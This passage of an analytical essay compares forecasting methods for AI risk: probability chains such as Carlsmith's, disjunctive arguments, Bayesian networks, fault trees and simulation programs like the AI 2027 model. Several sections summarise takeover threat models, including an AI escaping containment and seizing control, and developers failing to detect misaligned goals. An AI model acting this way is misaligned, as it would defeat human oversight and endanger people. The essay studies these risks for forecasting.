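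Granting the third step, on cost, would raise the total to 10%. This step affects the total most, and its 16% rested on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that an AGI would probably need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much. They judged existing hardware about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. For work that AI can already do, forecasters can now look at what the AI costs instead of using this comparison. Even if all the technical steps succeeded, the five steps about derailment would limit the total to 38%.

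### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at best an even chance of surviving each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, whereas prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%. In *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that people can make almost any proposition look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, a method he calls "doomed".

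The case is less damning than it sounds, because the first four stages account for most of the reduction in the forecast. Raising the combined probability of the last two stages from Silver's 25% to 75% would have raised the original forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%. Yudkowsky also grants that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015.

His charge combines several errors that can occur separately. One is failing to update on the earlier steps: forecasters may write "given that the first four stages happened" and still picture the world as they currently see it, without asking what kind of world would have produced those four results. Carlsmith made every premise after the first explicitly conditional, and he noted that premise 4 becomes much more likely once premises 2 and 3 are true. He may still have updated too little on premise 5. Replying to Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's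 "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he said he had been thinking about revising his 40% estimate for that premise, because worlds with trillion-dollar failures and worlds with full disempowerment probably overlap more than he had allowed. Raising it to 60% would increase the product of his probabilities from 5.1% to 7.7%.

Soares, who works on AI risk, thought that an underlying factor connected the premises, since a civilisation that ignores one warning will probably ignore the next. Carlsmith agreed that general incompetence could link several premises, but saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives. He preferred to make any such common factor a separate premise. A Bayesian network can show a shared cause directly instead of leaving it implicit in the conditional probabilities, as a chain does.

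Forecasters can also treat an optional step as a required one, as the small example did with computing power. In Carlsmith's argument, the likely cases are premises 2 and 3. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or developers might fail at alignment even if it is fairly easy. Premises 4 to 6 are less likely to be optional, because almost any catastrophe of this kind would involve all of them. Carlsmith says his estimate is a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said these scenarios made up no more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

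Forecasters may also avoid extreme probabilities. Soares argued that those who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%, so multiplying n steps produces about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps would then produce 1.6% and three would produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this in an appendix to his report, which shortens the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%. If he had been choosing middling numbers, the shorter version should have given a probability several times higher than the longer one. But this is a weak test, because he had grown used to the original six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree. If anything, the shorter argument should have given a slightly higher probability than the original, since it no longer requires strong incentives.

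Soares's quick estimates came to 77% with the three-premise version and 69% with the six-premise version, and he blamed the drop on the fallacy. That 8-point drop is small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Thorstad's 0.1% and Kokotajlo's 98% also show that people can still reach extreme estimates when they use a chain. Readers can't tell from Carlsmith's text whether his 40% on premise 5 came from timidity or from the evidence, but they can examine the reasons he gives.

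The last error is to leave out entirely different routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, as well as catastrophes from misaligned AI that doesn't seek power. He didn't present it as an estimate of all existential risk from AI, and anyone who quotes it that way makes this error. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland gave 30% for scenarios that satisfy all six premises and a separate figure of 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI.

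### Can a theorem be a fallacy?

The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so multiplying can't be the mistake. If the final probability is wrong, either some of the input probabilities are wrong or the listed steps don't match the outcome. "Multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore a poor objection on its own, and a critic needs to name a probability that should be higher or a route to the outcome that the chain leaves out.

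Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Kaufman had used this method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate a ridiculous example of the multiple stage fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he saw no other plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that it is hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb them. But he said that businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying the share of people who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate.

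That comparison makes AI forecasts look better supported by data than they are. A business can count how many customers reach each step, but forecasters have no set of worlds in which AI did $1 trillion of damage, so they can't count how many ended in disempowerment.

Some claims do require many things to happen, though, and stating them as one claim can hide this. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. An intuitive overall estimate could easily be too high for a less absurd story of the same kind. A commenter on his draft report said that good geopolitical forecasters often use short chains, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake about AI capabilities, so a method that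 lowers estimates may do more harm there.

### Counting the ways to fail

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins humanity's future within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival requires several things to go right. A leading organisation needs a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal technical problem coming. The organisation also has to tell real solutions from fake ones and keep its technology from leaking. Failure at any one of these could be enough for ruin, so his argument is disjunctive ("this or this or this"), whereas Carlsmith's is conjunctive ("this and this and this").

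If the possible failures are independent and have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ).

This formula can inflate an estimate as easily as a chain can deflate one. If ten failures each have a 10% chance, the formula gives a 65% chance that at least one happens. Someone who overestimates each chance at 20% gets 89%. In a chain of ten required steps, a probability of 90% for each step gives a 35% chance that all ten happen, and someone who underestimates each at 80% gets 11%. In both cases, an error of 10 percentage points on each item moves the answer by 24 points.

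Ignoring shared causes has the same effect. If all ten failures would come from one underlying weakness, and that weakness has a 10% chance of existing, the chance of ruin is 10%, not 65%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* notes that people seldom write out such calculations. They just say the case is disjunctive and leave the listener with the impression of a large total, so nobody can check the parts.

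Soares anticipated the objection about shared causes. He agrees that an organisation able to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the individual probabilities. Adding problems to the list can't lower that chance below the probability that humanity is far more competent than he expects. He thinks that probability is low, citing the US government's response to COVID-19. So his 90% estimate depends much more on this one judgement than on the length of his list.

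He also admits that some items trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Anyone who doubts this has to multiply by another probability, so the disjunctive case also contains a conjunctive step.

Some parts of the problem do seem disjunctive. Lifland complained that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one dangerous system, when safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys one. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. A reader picturing a single careful company might give the premise a far lower probability. Carlsmith accepted that the report could have stressed this more, but thought that estimating the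 chance of a good future overall would bring in too many other questions, such as human misuse of AI.

The same probabilities can give different totals, because a model can join some conditions with "and" and others with "or". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries to reproduce Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 70% from four probabilities: 0.95, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Multiplying all four gives 49%, but the paper arrives at 73%. That matches a model that requires two of the conditions and at least one of the other two: 0.95 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2).

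### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) begins with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and the paper describes two ways each could fail. Scientific barriers or a ban on AI research could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

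*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply, welcomes this as a reversal of the usual approach, since it starts by assuming destruction and then looks for what would prevent it. But the arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's. Cappelen and his co-authors compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese: disaster gets through only if every slice has a hole. The probability of doom is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of doom is about 6%, and if each is 90%, it is about 66%.

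A forecaster who avoids extreme numbers will therefore get a low probability of doom from this framework, despite its pessimistic starting point. A longer time span raises that probability. In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they are considering alignment failures over thousands of years, and a safeguard is much less likely to hold for that long than until 2070.

Soares also suggested listing the conditions for survival, but in his version humanity needs all of them. His comments on Carlsmith give an example with three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out pretty easy, and a research culture that approaches it seriously and competently. He assigned them purely illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might not need all three to survive, since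 a less competent field might still solve an easy problem.

The chance of doom here depends more on whether humanity needs all such developments or only one of them than on the exact probabilities. If someone gives each of four hopeful developments an independent 50% chance, the chance of doom is 6% if any one of them would be enough, and 94% if humanity needs all four.

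## What do Bayesian networks add?

A Bayesian network represents a shared cause, such as the general incompetence that worried Soares, as a variable with its own probability. Anyone can change that probability and recalculate the probabilities that depend on it.

A Bayesian network consists of a diagram and a set of tables. The diagram shows variables joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents needs only one set of probabilities.

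The missing arrows matter too. Once someone knows the states of a variable's parents, learning about any other variable shouldn't change their probability for it, unless that other variable lies further along the arrows. Under this assumption, the probability of any complete combination of states breaks down into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × ... × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

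This factorisation is the chain rule with shorter conditions. Each variable depends only on its parents, instead of on everything earlier in the list.

### Computing power as a shared cause

The three invented claims form a small network, with an arrow from each claim to any claim it affects. Growth in computing power (K) affects both the automation of coding (A) and AI's ability to set research directions soon afterwards (B), and A also affects B. The probabilities below are new and again illustrative.

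| Claim | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| K | none | 0.7 |
| A | K is true | 0.7 |
| A | K is false | 0.3 |
| B | A and K are both true | 0.6 |
| B | A is true and K is false | 0.2 |

B's full table has two more rows, for cases in which A is false, but they don't affect the chance that A and B both come true. That can happen with K or without it:

- With K: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294
- Without K: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018

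The total is 0.31. Someone working with a chain could easily get a lower answer. They might correctly calculate P(A) as 0.58, then estimate B by averaging 0.6 and 0.2 according to the 70% chance of K, which gives 0.48 and a product of 0.28. This is too low because it keeps K at 70% after assuming that A has come true. A is much more likely when computing power keeps growing, so assuming A raises the probability of K to 84%. B then has a probability of 0.54, and the product is 0.31. A careful forecaster can therefore get the right answer from a chain, but has to make the correction unaided.

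The network is more useful when the forecaster learns something new. If K turns out to be false, the chance of A and B together drops from 0.31 to 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. If K turns out to be true, the chance rises to 0.42. Evidence can also change probabilities against the direction of the arrows, as when learning A raised the probability of K. An arrow therefore doesn't have to stand for a cause, but whether it does matters when somebody intervenes. If a government brought about A by giving one company a secret algorithm, computing power wouldn't become any more likely to keep growing.

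A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. K, A and B need 1, 2 and 4, or seven in all. A plain list of the eight possible combinations would also need seven, since the eighth follows from the others. The network needs as many as the list because every pair of variables has an arrow between them. Larger networks with few arrows need far fewer probabilities than a list. Twenty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need no more than 160, whereas a full list would need over a million.

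### Decisions and faults

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also includes decisions, which somebody chooses, and values, which measure how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose a government could limit chip sales and so reduce the probability of K from 0.7 to 0.2. The chance of A and B together would fall from 0.31 to 0.13. If the government regarded that outcome as a loss of 100 units, the limit would reduce the average loss by 18 units, and would be worth imposing if its drawbacks amounted to less than that.

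A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards through the events that could produce it. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, and an OR gate requires at least one. In a Bayesian network, each gate is a probability table containing only zeros and ones. Engineers have long used fault trees for nuclear power plants. The simplest calculations assume that the events at the bottom are independent. This assumption fails when they share a cause, such as a power cut that disables both a pump and its backup.

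Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combined the two kinds of diagram. They considered an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds humans in every respect, then seizes control and causes a catastrophe. Six conditions have to hold:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
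- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

An AND gate joins the six, as in Carlsmith's argument, but OR gates further down allow alternative routes. For example, people could create the seed AI by designing something new or by emulating a human brain, and a catch-all branch covers other methods. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research.

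They were also unsure about some of the gates. They labelled one "AND/OR?" because they didn't know whether safety measures taken before self-improvement could make up for failed measures during it. Suppose the earlier measures have a 20% chance of failing and the later ones an independent 40% chance. If either set is enough for safety, the chance of failure is 8%, because both sets must fail. If both sets are needed, it is 52%. A forecaster who found the two gates equally plausible could average the results and get 30%. This is a simple way to express structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about which variables and relations belong in the model.

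Modelers can easily choose the wrong gate by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures to contain the resulting superintelligence fail. In their next sentence, they restate the point but require both failures. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, the chance that containment fails would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

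### Mapping the whole argument

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) attempted something larger in 2021 and 2022, starting from a map of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), divides the debate into connected modules:

- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence
- possible paths to high-level machine intelligence
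- how quickly capabilities would then advance, and whether they would jump suddenly
- whether training would produce systems that pursue goals of their own
- how much safety research would help
- ways in which people could lose control

The modules let readers trace how one dispute affects another. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself. That affects how fast its abilities could grow, and therefore the chance of catastrophe.

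The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating decision models. Users could replace any estimate with their own. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis on automating this work, shows a demonstration version with Carlsmith's argument as the "inside view", an estimate based on how the catastrophe would come about. This version weighed that estimate against "outside view" estimates from other sources.

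The planned expert elicitation (the systematic collection of experts' judgements) didn't get as far. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, explains that the team couldn't simply ask for dates and probabilities, because experts who define high-level machine intelligence differently would be answering different questions, and some reject the concept altogether. The team therefore began with a task in which people sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. They had tried it on each other but not yet on outside experts. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to the project's posts, says that the team also treated readers' comments as a form of elicitation. The abstract of the 2022 report says that the software can incorporate probabilities, but the abstract gives no forecast.

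The team's caution was reasonable, because averaging the probabilities of two experts who disagree about the diagram would give a result neither believes. Without expert probabilities, though, the model could show where people disagreed but not how much each disagreement mattered.

A contest entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, by a specialist in modelling inference rather than AI, does have a full set of numbers. Its network has 11 yes-or-no variables leading to a catastrophe caused by misaligned AGI. The author borrowed the logic of a murder trial. Just as a suspect needs means, motive and opportunity, the AI needs enough power, a misaligned goal and a way around human control. The AI also has to exist, and people's desire to build and deploy it affects the outcome. The author put the risk of catastrophe at 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100, and the chance of AGI being built by 2070 at 32%.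 Assuming that AGI has been built raises the 2070 risk to 5.3%.

The shared causes roughly triple the estimated risk in this case. Using the author's central estimates for 2070, the network gives a risk of about 1.6%, close to the published figure, which comes from thousands of runs with varied inputs. Treating the five direct causes of the catastrophe as independent would give only about 0.5%. The network's estimate is higher because a workable AGI design makes power, misaligned goals, escape from control and AGI itself all more likely.

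The network also includes a link from danger to incentive. If an AI has misaligned goals and could escape control, the chance that developers want it is 1% if they can see this and 80% if they can't. The central estimates imply a risk of about 2.9% when such dangers are hidden and 0.2% when they are visible. Carlsmith's chain covers this only partly, through its condition that unsafe systems still look attractive to deploy. Anyone who accepts the diagram has a strong reason to study how well developers can detect dangerous features.

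The final risk estimate still depends on guesses, including a 20% chance that the world's systems would be vulnerable enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe through them. The estimate is proportional to this figure, so raising it to 50%, which is within the author's range of uncertainty, would increase the estimate from 1.7% to 4.2%.

### Narrower risks

No AI takeover has happened, so there are no past cases to compare these models with. Several researchers have instead applied Bayesian networks to cyber attacks, which are frequent enough to provide some base rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes the approach of SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk. The paper accompanies a set of models of how criminals and states could misuse language models in cyber attacks.

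Each SaferAI model covers one combination of attacker, target and method. The researchers' example has 560 possible combinations, so they select a few that are plausible and representative. For each, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. For instance, 50 groups making four attempts each, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year on average. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the average would rise to $40 million a year.

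To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers rank tasks from a benchmark by difficulty. They ask experts to imagine a language model that can do every task up to a certain level but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then judge, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model is to develop a particular kind of malware. Repeating this at about five difficulty levels links benchmark scores to each part of the attack.

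An attack's chance of success depends on a sequence of steps. Some steps are all required, others are alternatives, and sometimes choosing one method rules out another. Murray and colleagues represent these relations with pieces of fault trees inside a Bayesian network. They prefer this to an ordinary fault tree because a network can include causes that several steps share, such as the attacker's skill, and lets them update the estimates on new evidence.

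They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities or the model's final estimate were correct.

SaferAI's models still leave out some important connections. For example, more people will probably attempt attacks if AI makes them more likely to succeed, but the models don't include that link. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI makes attacks easy, in which case 100 attackers each have a 20% chance of success. Otherwise, 20 attackers each have a 5% chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 10.5, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives only 7.5.

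One critic of this approach suggested showing cybersecurity experts what an AI system can do and asking them directly for the annual risk. Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that, in the group's experience, elicitation works better with the more detailed model. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed model omits attack methods nobody has listed, whereas an expert judging a whole attack can allow for them. Experts may well find narrow questions easier without giving more accurate totals, and only a comparison with actual attacks could settle whether the totals are more accurate.

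Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk. AI companies have published thresholds at which they will add safeguards, but many rely on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the group proposes breaking such thresholds into measurable variables and connecting them in a network. They illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or other information. The network would combine capability tests, expert opinion and data on attacks, and update the risk estimate as each changed.

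Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as an imaginary sample whose size reflects the expert's confidence. For example, an expert's estimate of a 30% success rate might have the weight of ten cases, three of them successes. If 30 of 50 real attempts then succeeded, the combined estimate would be 33 successes out of 60, or 55%. The expert's opinion loses influence as data accumulate. The paper offers a way to construct thresholds but doesn't propose a definitive one.

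### The costs

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reported on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the SaferAI and Berkeley proposals. Many participants had doubts about how much information detailed models need. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Logic can fill in some of them. In the contest entry's table for catastrophe, 30 of the 32 rows contain zero because something essential for catastrophe is missing. The modeller can also give each cause its own chance of producing the effect and combine these chances with an OR gate. Ten causes then need only ten numbers, but the modeller has to assume that the causes act independently.

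Getting the numbers from experts takes a lot of work. SaferAI's models often have tens of parameters, and for each one experts give a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. With 20 parameters, five levels of AI capability and two rounds of estimates, one expert would provide 800 numbers. Murray and colleagues say a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the risk. They have tried language models as substitute experts. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses them to extract networks from written arguments. If the work stays slow, AI capabilities and attackers' tactics may change before a model is finished.

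Workshop participants warned that a complicated Bayesian network built on sparse data can look precise while depending heavily on weak assumptions. Each model also covers only a small part of the possible harm, so its estimate may be closer to a minimum than to the total. A partial estimate can be good enough for comparing two safeguards, but the omissions are a serious weakness when checking risk against a threshold, because they can make an unacceptable risk look acceptable.

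Bayesian networks can't contain loops, which is a particular problem for forecasts of transformative AI because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The usual solution is to make a separate copy of each variable for every period, so that AI capability in 2027 affects research speed in 2027, which affects capability in 2028. Ten variables over five years become 50, with further arrows between the years. The modeller can reuse the same probability tables every year only if the process stays the same, which is doubtful when AI is taking over the research. SaferAI's models avoid most of these difficulties by covering a single year, but a forecast of transformative AI usually has to look further ahead.

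The structure is also a judgement, and a mistake in it can be hard to notice. Suppose a forecaster leaves out the arrow from K to B and gives B the average probability of 0.48 whenever A is true. The probability of A and B together changes only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28. But if computing power stops growing, which is when the forecaster most needs the network, the missing arrow more than doubles the estimate, from 0.06 to 0.14.

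Participants at the workshop expected the field to need several models instead of a single correct one. Comparing them would show which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which safeguard works best may be more useful than agreement about the exact amount of damage. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the models differ in important ways, because models that all leave out the same arrow could agree and still be wrong.

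## What do forecasts written as programs and simulations add?

Bayesian networks can't easily represent feedback, because their arrows can't form loops. A program can repeat a calculation for every month of a forecast and use each result as the starting point for the next. It can also work directly with quantities, such as the number of months left until a milestone, instead of splitting them into a few states. Forecasters use programs both for quick estimates and for the best-known models of when AI will automate its own development.

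### A small estimate in Squiggle

Squiggle is a free programming language for estimates, made by the nonprofit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). A Squiggle variable can hold a probability distribution instead of a single number. For example, "3 to 7" stands for a quantity that the author is 90% sure lies between 3 and 7, with a 5% chance each of being lower or higher. Ordinary arithmetic works on these distributions.

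Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to complete software projects of a certain length. The forecaster thinks that the length AI can manage doubles every 3 to 7 months, and that it has to double another 4 to 10 times. With these invented numbers, the program has three lines:

```
monthsPerDoubling = 3 to 7
doublingsNeeded = 4 to 10
monthsPerDoubling * doublingsNeeded
```

Squiggle can calculate the answer by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing a random value from each range, multiplying the two, and repeating this a thousand times or more. If the two quantities are independent, the median is about 29 months and the 90% range is about 16 to 54 months.

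Multiplying the two low ends gives 12 months, and multiplying the two high ends gives 70. The 90% range would be that wide if the two quantities were fully correlated. It is narrower because they are independent, so they are rarely extreme at the same time. The chance that both fall below their low ends is 1 in 400.

Some correlation between the two ranges is plausible. If long projects need skills that developers find hard to train, each doubling will probably take longer and AI may need more doublings. The program treats the ranges as independent unless its author specifies a correlation. The median is 29 months either way, but the chance of waiting more than four years is 9% if the ranges are independent and 17% if they are fully correlated.

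### One function for many questions

A Squiggle program can also define a function of time. In this example, a function could take any number of months and return the chance that AI has reached the goal by then. Assuming independence, it would return 31% for 24 months, 72% for 36 and 91% for 48. Anyone can then use it to get a probability for a date that the forecaster never considered.

*Scorable Functions*, from QURI, proposes that forecasters submit programs like this instead of single answers. A scorable function returns a probabilistic prediction for whatever inputs a judge chooses, so the judge can score it automatically. One function might predict life expectancy for every country and every year from 2025 to 2100, which is nearly 15,000 predictions.

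Critics of the idea replied that most forecasters don't think in functions. Someone might expect current trends to continue until around 2030, when a cure for cancer adds three years to life expectancy in rich countries, and half as much in poorer countries two years later. This is more natural to write as a sentence than as code, but nobody can score the sentence until someone adds estimates of uncertainty. One early enthusiast has since lost interest and expects people to ask a language model when they need a forecast.

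A function that predicts, for each month until 2035, the length of tasks AI can complete would produce more than a hundred predictions, but they would all depend on the same few trends. If the forecaster misjudged the pace of progress, nearly all of them would be wrong. Scoring them all would therefore be a much weaker test than scoring a hundred unrelated forecasts.

Squiggle also can't update estimates from data. Languages such as Stan and PyMC are built to do this, taking a user's initial beliefs and a set of observations and calculating what the user should now believe. If the latest doubling took four months, Stan could calculate how far to narrow the "3 to 7". A Squiggle user has to judge that and type in a new range. But Squiggle programs are short and easy for others to read, and QURI has built a tool, Squiggle AI, that drafts them with a language model.

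### From brains to feedback loops

Models of AI timelines have been the main test of forecasts written as programs. Most of these models rest on estimates of how much computing power advanced AI will need. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report (2020) based its estimate on how much computing it would take to train something like a human brain. Cotra also forecast improvements in algorithms and counted them as extra computing power. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute. For example, ten times as much computing power and algorithms five times as efficient give 50 times the effective compute. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050.

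Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept this approach and added a feedback loop. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, which AI takes over as effective compute grows. This speeds up research, which increases effective compute further. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, has the same loop and also includes AI's effects on the wider economy, which affect AI progress. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

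Davidson's own settings gave 2040. Since then, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that with updated figures the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. New data therefore moved the forecast by about a decade while the model's structure stayed the same.

### The AI 2027 model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and then surpass humans. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because AGI could arrive decades later than that year but only a few years earlier.

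A program supported the scenario by forecasting a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extended METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. It worked as follows:

- Start in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability.
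- Assume that the first doubling takes about 4.5 months. Later doublings either take just as long (exponential growth) or take 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth).
- Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and a co-author chose a month and a half.
- Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
- Shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

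The choice between the two kinds of growth is an example of structural uncertainty, because it concerns the shape of the curve and not just the numbers. If a working year has 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings. These take 73 months with exponential growth and 37 months with superexponential growth, before allowing for any help from AI.

### titotal's critique

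In June 2025 the physicist titotal published a long critique of the model, and the superexponential curve was one of its main targets. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1). AI in the model would therefore reach any time horizon by then, even if it could initially manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond. The forecasters had given little reason for choosing 10% and had attached no uncertainty to it.

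titotal also fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. They matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data couldn't settle which was right, so the forecast depended on which curve the modeller preferred.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters agree that many curves fit the data but defend superexponential growth. They argue that an infinite time horizon is less strange than it sounds. METR measures tasks by how long humans need for them, so an AI that outperformed humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. It could reach that point with finite effective compute only if its horizon grew faster than exponentially. The forecasters now think they should have given superexponential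 growth more than the 45% weight they gave it. Their argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

titotal's most damaging find was a mistake in the code for the last step. Running the model backwards from 2025 implied that AI progress had sped up by more than half since 2022, although one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution at between 3% and 30%. Correcting the mistake moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. The group also made changes suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. Together, all the changes moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

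In the more elaborate version of the model, titotal found that the write-up and the code didn't match. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, to predict when AI would reach the level of the best humans. The code never used that curve and instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in. Someone who read only the write-up would have thought the forecast relied more on data than it did. The group acknowledged problems with how it had combined the parts of this version and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

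### A five-year shift

In December 2025 the group replaced the program with the AI Futures Model. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but based on effective compute instead of calendar time, so it predicts slower progress if growth in computing power slows. In the model, AI also speeds up research gradually, first by taking over coding and later through better research taste. Running many simulations with different settings produces a range of dates.

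With every setting at its median, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, assuming superexponential growth. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down this difference of almost five years.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for growth in time horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can automate coding fully | 2 years |
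| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

The two-year item has several causes. Researchers use up the easier ideas first, so the same effort achieves less over time, but in the old model, if AI permanently doubled the research effort, software improved twice as fast forever. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before a superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.

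New measurements account for much less of the shift. Time horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than expected, which added 0.6 years. The group says improving the model changed its views more than the new evidence did.

Readers should be cautious about the ranges that forecasting programs produce. The AI 2027 model varied most of its settings from one simulation to the next, so its range of dates covered much of the uncertainty about their values. But every simulation contained the same mistake about diminishing returns. The new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date.

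### Kwa's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published the eight-parameter alternative to the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder can shift by two decades depending on whether it assumes that time horizons grow superexponentially, which is much the same assumption titotal had objected to. Kwa considers time horizon too poorly defined for anyone to settle that question, and his model doesn't use time horizons.

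It consists of two equations. The first gives the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient, by multiplying three things:

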